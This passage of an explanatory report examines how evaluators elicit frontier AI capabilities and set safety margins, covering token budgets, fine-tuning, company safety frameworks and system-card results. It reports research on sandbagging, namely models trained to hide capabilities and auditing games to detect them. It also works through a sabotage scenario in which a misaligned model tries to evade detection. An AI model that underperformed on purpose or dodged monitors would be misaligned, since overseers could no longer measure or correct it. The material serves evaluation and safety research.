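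Larger gaps have appeared when outsiders were invited to try elicitation. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two security competitions, where players find hidden strings by breaking codes or exploiting deliberately vulnerable software. Their organisation, Palisade Research, had used its own agent to set the difficulty of the first competition. That agent solved 14 of 20 challenges, while three outside agents each solved 19. One of these outside teams had spent 17 hours designing its agent and another about 500. In the second competition, one outside agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two.

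These gaps don't show that only outsiders could have found the better methods. Palisade also entered Claude Code with a prompt written for such contests, and it also solved 19 of the 20. In the second competition, Palisade's agents did badly because their scaffolds weren't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. METR would probably call most of those failures spurious. The gaps are also between whole systems, which may have used different models.

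A small amount of computing can be enough to improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised one agent's score on a set of beginner-level security challenges by more than 40% of its original value, using eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, or the equivalent, and no outside help.

More recent work focuses on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. All six used the same simple scaffold, which summarised old material when the context filled up and let the model submit several answers.

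| Benchmark | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
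| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the budget increased so little. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed with over 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 problems, so it amounts to about one and a half problems.

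McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when nobody had told the model which one was correct. The scores are therefore oracle unions over each run's answers. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks but didn't change the pattern of gains from larger budgets.

The gains in cybersecurity have been larger. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher budget cost about $10. Later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the best models' time horizon on security tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about two hours to 14 hours.

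Fixed token budgets distort results most on the longest tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded every model as unable to do it.

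But running out of budget doesn't prove that a model would have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench security challenges it failed, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget helped unevenly on Cybench but didn't help on a benchmark of defensive security work. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when agents can check their own work, and finds that newer models make better use of them. It now tries to identify a "minimum informative budget" by raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks.

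Fine-tuning can also raise scores a lot or hardly at all. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt, before releasing gpt-oss, to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. In biology, scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser better. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and browsing rarely helped, the gain was within the margin of error. Several other methods, including training on successful solutions and choosing among possible next steps, each added less than four percentage points.

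Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the remaining cybersecurity failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management, which OpenAI had tried to correct in earlier training. This fits METR's 2024 finding that a well-trained model is hard to improve much further. The large gaps mostly appeared where the original setup lacked something basic, such as the model's cooperation, a suitable tool or enough tokens. An evaluator can check the transcripts for such omissions, but may not recognise one until someone else supplies what was missing.

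### Testing elicitation on a hidden capability

Evaluators can't normally check whether their elicitation found everything a model can do, because they don't know the model's full capabilities. Researchers get around this by hiding a known capability in a model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can judge an elicitation method by how much of that score it recovers without the password.

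Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used. When they had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often worked if the model's first attempts weren't too bad.

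Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test as a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, some with hidden capabilities, and the second had to identify those models. Prompting was unreliable. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding capabilities, but it also improved some models that were hiding nothing. The second team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

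The reason a score rose matters less when estimating a ceiling. If one demonstration improves an honest model, that model's original score was too low, too. A single example is unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. With thousands of examples, it would be much harder to separate elicitation from teaching.

The two experiments had different results on whether the demonstrations must come from the task being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on some problems also unlocked others, even when different passwords protected them. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks didn't work. Taylor's models were built to resist the evaluators, which may explain the difference and makes that result the safer one to plan for.

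Recovering a planted capability may show only that it was badly hidden. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises this objection to earlier models with planted capabilities, which prompting or further training easily brought out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that in every such test, developers designed the model to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform some other way might respond differently. Researchers also can't plant a capability beyond what they know how to elicit, so these tests provide little evidence about the highest levels of ability.

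Even so, failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is much better evidence of inability than failure under many prompts. But good demonstrations are hard to get, and nobody can write them for a task that no human can do. Redwood Research points out that human examples may even make a model worse, because models sometimes work best with approaches that people don't use. On one set of research-engineering tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants.

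### How to set a safety margin

METR recommends adding a safety margin to the measured capability to account for improvements made after the evaluation, whether by the developer before the next evaluation or by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model. The evaluators then declare that the margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR doesn't ask them to rule out methods they don't know of, since another team that tried a hundred strategies might find a good one within a week.

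How to justify a margin depends on what it has to cover. Redwood Research distinguishes between elicitation that bounds what people could get a model to do and elicitation that bounds how the model might behave in use. To bound what people could do, a red team stands in for them, and the evaluator compares the team's skills, numbers and resources with theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more capable than the lone terrorists they represent. The contractors wouldn't be more capable than everyone who publishes work on improving AI models, but they could use the same publications as the terrorists.

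To bound how an untrusted model might behave, the evaluator has to replace it with one that is at least as dangerous, for instance by training it on the task. Comparing teams of people doesn't help here, because something in real use might bring out behaviour that the tests did not. Small errors can also matter more. Suppose a model could cause serious harm by succeeding at any one of many tasks. If training removes nearly all its underperformance, its average score will look right, but remaining underperformance on a single task may make the bound wrong.

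OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a stronger model, o3, which it had already judged to fall short of its threshold for high risk. Even after the worst-case training, gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. Better scaffolds would probably improve both models, so this comparison may stay valid longer than an absolute score. But if OpenAI misjudged o3, the comparison carries that mistake over to gpt-oss. OpenAI can also monitor or withdraw o3, while it can't recall gpt-oss from people who have downloaded it.

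Past evaluations offer a more direct way to choose a number. METR suggests checking them later by having another team try to beat the original score, and by comparing projected performance with what agents actually achieved. For each earlier model, the evaluator could then calculate

gap = best score anyone later reached − best score in the original evaluation,

using the same tasks and the same rules against false successes. Suppose the evaluator has n such gaps and sets the margin at the largest. If the new model's gap is as likely to fall at any place in the ranking as any other, the chance that it exceeds the margin is 1/(n + 1). With nine earlier models, that chance is 10%, and getting it down to 5% would take 19.

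Few evaluators have records for 19 comparable models, and the assumption is doubtful anyway. If newer models benefit more from large budgets, as AISI found, the next gap will probably be bigger than the earlier ones. For task length, it makes more sense to measure the gap as a ratio than as a difference. In AISI's security tests, an evaluator limited to 2.5 million tokens per run would have had to multiply the measured length by about seven just to account for users with 50 million.

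Forecasting from runs with smaller token budgets could reduce guesswork. On AISI's security tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or roughly 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would score about 41% with 200 million. It might not continue, as scores on other benchmarks levelled off well below this budget. Barnett and Thiergart argue that forecasts need a track record before anyone relies on them, and there may be too few generations of models to establish one before models become dangerous.

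How long the margin has to last depends on who controls the model. If the model stays on a developer's secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and add safeguards if the results get worse. The margin then has to cover only the improvement that could occur before the developer next evaluates the model and responds. Once the weights are public or stolen, the margin has to cover any improvement anyone discovers for as long as people can run the model.

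## What do safety frameworks, laws and official guidance say about the elicitation gap?

A developer has to decide how hard to search for better elicitation methods and how much margin to add for those it doesn't find. Many leading companies have published safety policies that are relevant to these decisions, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. They usually name dangerous capability levels and link them to protections, so a company that underestimates its model may not protect it enough.

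Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take quite different approaches, but neither the companies' policies nor the Code's elicitation requirement has a rule for combining results from several methods. An evaluator could follow any of them and report the best single method's score, the perfect selector's score or the oracle union.

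| Text | Required elicitation | Whose resources | Margin for better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version of July 2026 | No set standard | Depends on the threshold, from novices to well-funded teams | No set figure |
| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | Best available scaffolds and highest settings, with almost no refusals | The high end of likely attackers | No set figure, but results count as a lower bound |
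| EU Code of Practice | At least state of the art | Relevant misuse actors and expected users | No figure in the elicitation requirement |

### Anthropic's retreat from fixed numbers

Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company was to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger protections.

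Both the spending target and the sixfold buffer had problems. A developer can meet a spending target by rerunning one method thousands of times without trying another that would solve new tasks. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, included in a log of the policy's revisions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began tracking such gaps. In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence.

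The buffer was expressed as an increase in scale, whereas evaluations measure outcomes such as the share of tasks solved or the length of task a model can handle. Converting one into the other requires a reliable trend relating the two. AISI's results on token budgets, for example, don't show how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain from more tokens.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with more general requirements. Its evaluators had to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance as it had before. It would repeat its assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training)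 or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Better elicitation could therefore prompt a new assessment even if the underlying model hadn't changed.

The complete rewrite of February 2026 also dropped these requirements. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets no level of elicitation and no margin. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about the capabilities of all its public models. Anthropic can reassess old models with new methods for each report, but its conditions for an earlier update don't mention finding a better method for an existing model.

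The four smaller revisions between April and July 2026 mostly changed the definitions of thresholds and the rules for reviewing Risk Reports. Anthropic must now seek outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, requests it. Anthropic must choose reviewers who understand how capability evaluations can mislead. These reviewers could object to weak elicitation, but the policy has no standard for them to cite.

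The consequences of a capability estimate are also less fixed than they used to be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

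There is a reasonable case for leaving out an elicitation standard, since techniques change faster than policies and Anthropic had already found its own numbers unworkable. But without one, outsiders can no longer check whether Anthropic's evaluators did what they had promised.

### What Anthropic's thresholds imply

The thresholds still partly indicate whose resources an evaluator should assume. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it considers a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. An evaluator who used the same prompt and budget for both would misjudge at least one of the risks.

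One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Suppose a task costs $1,000 when a person does it and each attempt by the model costs $500. The model can make ten attempts within the limit. If it has a 20% chance of success each time, its pass@10 is 89%. Its pass@100 would be irrelevant because 100 attempts would cost $50,000.

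Even the 89% applies only if the model can tell which of its attempts worked. If it has replaced all the researchers, none are left to check, so the more relevant figure is its score when it chooses among its own attempts.

Sabotage by a misaligned model calls for another calculation, because a model that someone catches may not get another try. Anthropic suggests that developers could show that their models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally have to go unnoticed. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding unnoticed, a 20% chance of detection and a 75% chance of failing unnoticed. If the first detection ends the attempts, the chance of eventual success is

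0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%,

however many attempts the model could otherwise make. An ordinary pass@10 would be 40%. An evaluator who ran independent attempts and counted any success would overstate this risk, although the simpler calculation might be a useful upper bound if nobody knows the detection rate.

### OpenAI's lower bound

Under OpenAI's more specific standard, evaluations should approximate the full capability that an adversary in the company's threat model could extract. Evaluators use the model's highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They should also account for the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release its weights.

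The estimate therefore depends on a prediction about access. A thief who stole the weights of a hosted model could also fine-tune it, whatever access OpenAI had planned to allow. OpenAI deals with theft mainly through security controls. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry argue that neither use of their products nor stolen weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. That argument is hard to make without estimating what a thief could elicit.

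In its safety framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. It promises to allow for this uncertainty, watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. The framework doesn't set a numerical margin for the uncertainty or a deadline for reassessment.

OpenAI's decision process fits awkwardly with this principle. Before release, each covered model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the model stays below them, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't reached that level and recommend no further action. But the test scores are only a lower bound on the model's capability, so they can't justify that conclusion unless the thresholds are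 low enough to allow for the higher scores that better elicitation methods might produce. The group can also consider other evidence or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

Without a rule for combining methods, the result of an automated test can depend on which calculation the evaluator uses. If the indicative threshold were 50% in the earlier example of 100 tasks, the best single method would fall below it at 43%, but a perfect selector would exceed it at 51%, as would the oracle union at 61%. OpenAI could avoid this ambiguity by specifying the calculation along with the threshold.

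OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high recall, meaning they miss few models that have reached a threshold, and high precision, meaning they raise few false alarms. For a given threshold, using the union of the tasks solved by each elicitation method improves recall, because a success with any method counts. It may reduce precision, because the union includes lucky guesses and successes that no attacker could have recognised.

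OpenAI's framework mentions an upper bound only once, in discussing sandbagging. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI plans either to use elicitation that overcomes this or to work from a conservative upper bound on how well the model would have done otherwise. The framework doesn't specify how to calculate this bound. An evaluator might count every suspicious failure as a success, so a model that solved 43 tasks and seemed to fail another 12 deliberately would be credited with 55. This count would still miss any deliberate failures that looked genuine.

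*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomes the new version's attention to sandbagging and related risks. But it warns that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice, and doubts that OpenAI has a real plan for this.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one relies on legal thresholds for training compute. A model's legal category can therefore depend on its training compute, while its category under the Preparedness Framework depends on what evaluators manage to elicit.

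By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rewrite followed signs that OpenAI's Astra model was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI had earlier thought only that Astra might reach it, but had since gathered more evidence and run more evaluations.

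OpenAI based the designation on Astra's ability, "with the right tools and access", to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. A single method that succeeded on enough systems would be sufficient evidence. If different scaffolds worked on different systems, the union of their successes would be the more natural measure, because an attacker can change scaffolds between targets and usually knows when an exploit has worked.

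Better elicitation can't move a model above the Critical level, because that is the framework's highest. At that level, the elicitation gap matters mostly for the safeguards, which have to withstand the model's full capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach to safeguards, including sandboxed research environments, alignment tests and monitoring.

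### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In a 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that provides a buffer by flagging when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Evaluators were to give the model appropriate scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests would also cover systems people were likely to build with it. If progress sped up and the buffer no longer seemed adequate, the company could test more often or change the alert threshold.

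Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 70% and Google DeepMind expects scores to rise by 15 points before the next test. The alert threshold should then be 55%. If scores start rising twice as fast, the company can lower the threshold to 40%, or test twice as often and leave it at 55%.

Testing more often doesn't correct for poor elicitation, because an evaluator who uses the same weak scaffold every month will underestimate the model every month. If a better scaffold could add ten points, the evaluator has to either find that scaffold or set the alert threshold ten points lower.

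Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The main addition is a set of Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to a company post updated the same day (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, considers the new levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks to be improvements. However, it finds the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The choice of an "appropriate" scaffold for elicitation is one of those internal judgements.

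### The European standard

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, those that the Act classifies as posing a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

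Under Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, companies that sign the Code have to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which should minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. The elicitation must also match what relevant misuse actors could do and how people will probably use the model. The appendix's example techniques are adapting test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task), rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this standard and uses it to assess eight companies, including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

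In the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception is hard to use for elicitation, because a model's failure under a weak elicitation method rarely rules out the risk conclusively.

"State of the art" is also ambiguous when methods have different strengths, because the scaffold with the highest average score on a leaderboard may fail tasks that a simpler one solves. An evaluator who wants to minimise under-elicitation should therefore run several strong methods, but the requirement doesn't specify whether to report the best single method's result or count every task that at least one method solved.

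Some developers' policies may use similar terms. METR (2025) hosts a safety framework that requires state-of-the-art elicitation, "appropriate safety margins", and scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For elicitation, internal validity means that the score reflects the capability and not a bug or a loophole. External validity means that the score carries over to real use, and reproducibility means that another team could obtain it again. An oracle union from one run of each method may be hard to reproduce, because a second round of runs would solve a different set of tasks.

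### What it means to match a misuse actor

To match elicitation to a misuse actor, an evaluator has to decide which methods the actor can use, how many attempts they can make and whether they can recognise a success. These decisions determine which of the candidate capability estimates applies.

Suppose an actor can use a set of methods A, makes k independent attempts with each, and always recognises a success. The expected share of tasks they solve is

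(1/N) Σᵢ [1 − Πₘ (1 − p(i,m))ᵏ],

where the product runs over the methods in A. If the actor has only one method, this is pass@k. If k is 1, it is the expected oracle union. An actor who can't recognise a success gains nothing from extra attempts unless they have some other way to choose among them, such as a majority vote. Their score is then the average success chance of whichever method they use.

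The earlier example of 100 tasks gives very different results for different actors.

| Actor | Attempts per task | Expected tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who can't check results | One plain prompt | 37 |
| Novice who can check results | Five plain prompts | 49 |
| Skilled user who can't check results | One run of the tool agent | 43 |
| Skilled user who can check results | One run of each method | 61 |
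| Skilled user who can check results and has more money | Five runs of each method | 79 |

The novice who can check results solves more tasks than the skilled user who can't, so matching elicitation only to an actor's technical skill would rank these two in the wrong order. The rows with checking suit software exploits, while the rows without it are probably a better match for a novice with a laboratory protocol.

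The Code's minimum complicates this. A plain prompt may realistically imitate a novice, but it isn't state-of-the-art elicitation, and "at least" suggests that an evaluator can't rely on it alone. This reading also makes practical sense, because novices can download a good scaffold once an expert publishes it, so the methods available to them tend to catch up with those of experts. An evaluator could report the plain-prompt score alongside a higher estimate to show how much performance currently depends on the user's skill.

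Matching elicitation to the expected use can produce yet another number. If the developer sells the model only inside the agent loop, an ordinary customer can expect it to solve 39 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. That figure describes the product accurately, but it would be a poor guide to misuse if attackers could get around the loop and use all three methods. Under the Code, elicitation should match both expected use and misuse, so an evaluator may need to report a figure for each.

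The risk estimate also depends on whether the evaluator considers one actor or everyone who might try. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance of success per attempt at some dangerous task, and attempts are independent. A determined attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding. If 1,000 people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. OpenAI's standard of matching the high end of attackers covers the most capable individual or group but doesn't obviously cover many people each trying once. To estimate that risk, the evaluator would need pass@k, with k equal to the total number of attempts in the population, and a forecast of how many people would try.

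### Guidance on error in both directions

The requirements above mostly guard against scores that are too low. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about overfitting as well as underestimation. An evaluator can address both, even when imitating a determined attacker. An attacker benefits from adjusting a scaffold to a specific target, but a scaffold that exploits a quirk of a benchmark is useless against a real target. The evaluator should therefore search for elicitation methods as hard as the attacker would, then score the result on held-out tasks.

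### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. It lets developers choose their elicitation methods.

In its policy, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, its capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model, though it may summarise or redact these. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose, in general terms, when it removes something from the public version of a Risk Report.

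A developer could meet these commitments and still publish a score that is difficult to interpret. A score of 61% might be the share of tasks that at least one of three methods solved, with one run each, or the average score of a single very good method. A reader could tell which only if the developer also described its methods and runs.

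## What do developers and outside evaluators report in practice?

Developers publish many of their capability results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The figures include averages, pass@k scores and best cases, sometimes in the same document, so two scores that look alike may measure different things.

### What eight companies had reported by late 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies elicit their models' capabilities, using one recent model from each. It found details for three of the companies.

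| Model | Attempts | Scaffolds and other help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | pass@5 in a virology test, flexible token limits in cybersecurity | Resets and automatic summaries in one cybersecurity test; tools, agent scaffolds and a version without refusals in weapons-related tests |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | pass@12 in security contests and simulated networks, several runs in AI-research tests | Tools in cybersecurity; scaffolds, prompts and further training "where relevant" |
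| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity | Scaffolds in cybersecurity and AI research, tools in cybersecurity |

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned". They may have used elicitation techniques without describing them, but readers could not judge how hard the companies had tried.

Even the three detailed entries are hard to compare. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt, its pass@5 would be 41%, its pass@12 72% and its pass@50 over 99%. The comparison also doesn't specify whether Google averaged its 10 to 50 attempts or counted a task as solved after one success. OpenAI's system card didn't specify which evaluations used which scaffolds and prompts, so readers couldn't tell which method produced a given score.

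Google's AI-research tests used two arrangements, 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each totaling about 32 hours. Short runs suit tasks where a fresh start helps, and long runs suit tasks that need sustained work. An evaluator who reported only the higher total score would hide any tasks that the other arrangement suited.

When Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview with competitors' models, it showed two scores for some of them. Google explained in its notes that the higher score came from extra attempts. For xAI's Grok models, it was a majority vote over 64 answers, and for Anthropic's models, it came from running attempts in parallel and scoring them internally. In both cases the system had to choose an answer without the answer key, so neither score is an oracle union.

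### Single attempts and saturated tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model when the card was published in April 2026. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card's cybersecurity results, Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public security benchmark, because of infrastructure constraints. The model reached a pass@1 of 100% on those 35. It ran at the default effort setting with extended reasoning switched off, but had a tool for thinking between steps.

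On those 35 challenges, all four candidate ceilings are 100%, because no other method could improve on the score. Over the full 40, each lies between 87.5% and 100%, depending on how the model would do on the five that Anthropic left out. These numbers set no useful upper limit on the model's capability, because it might have solved much harder challenges. They also don't prove that the model is perfectly reliable. If Anthropic ran each challenge once, 35 successes out of 35 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average success probability of 92%.

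OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. How much room for improvement the ExploitGym score leaves depends on what kind of score it is.

In cybersecurity tests of GPT-5, OpenAI used pass@12, the share of tasks solved at least once in 12 attempts. If a model's pass@12 is 42.4%, a single attempt succeeds between 4.5% and 42.4% of the time on average. The average is 4.5% if the model has the same chance on every task, and 42.4% if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. A model with a single-attempt average of 42.4% would have a pass@12 of 99.9% if its chance were the same on every task, but only 42.4% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

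Anthropic also ran both benchmarks on Claude Mythos 5.1, so comparing the two companies' models would require the same number of attempts as well as the same tasks.

Results also depend on the model's settings, and the setting that uses the most computing isn't always the best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally listed "max effort" as the level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort", a lower setting. An evaluator who tested only at max effort would have underestimated the model on that test.

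### Best cases and comparisons with earlier models

Launch announcements tend to describe single achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists, among others, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are strong evidence that the model can do such work in at least one setup, but estimating how often it would succeed also requires counting the failed attempts.

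Anthropic reported the best result from its biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 along with other measures. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders rated their reports. A team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

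A low maximum is more informative than a low average, because a single good report from any team would have raised the maximum. But the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic traced to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model. If a faulty tool hampered every team, adding more teams wouldn't correct for it. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, an evaluator would try to fix such a fault and repeat the work.

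Anthropic also found weaknesses that look more like limits of the model itself. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work. A better interface probably wouldn't fix these weaknesses, though a scaffold that checked each claim of novelty might help.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision and doubts this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. Without a figure set beforehand, it is hard to say how large the elicitation gap could be before the decision would be wrong.

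Some safety arguments compare a new model with an older one instead of relying on an absolute score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly from the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It also considers Opus 5's alignment and its observed covert capabilities. If Anthropic elicited both models equally well, some errors cancel out in the comparison. But Opus 5 could be no more capable overall and still solve dangerous tasks that Fable 5 can't, if it does worse on other tasks. Results for each task would show whether this is the case.

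Google also reports where a model stands relative to two thresholds, an alert threshold and a higher critical capability level. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, Google reported that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level. A better scaffold might be enough to move a model from between the two thresholds to above the higher one, so the size of the elicitation gap matters more after a model reaches the alert threshold than before.

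### Results that change after the first evaluation

In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. "Cannot rule out" accurately describes a lower bound close to a threshold. Reporting the result this way let OpenAI start acting on the danger before further evaluations led it to classify Astra as Critical in September.

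New products can also make an evaluation out of date. OpenAI (2026) later added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about dots, its always-on agents. OpenAI describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities, and the underlying model is the same. But an agent that runs continuously has a different scaffold and budget from one that stops after a single task. It therefore counts here as a new method, and an evaluator would have to rerun the tests with it to see whether the solved set had changed.

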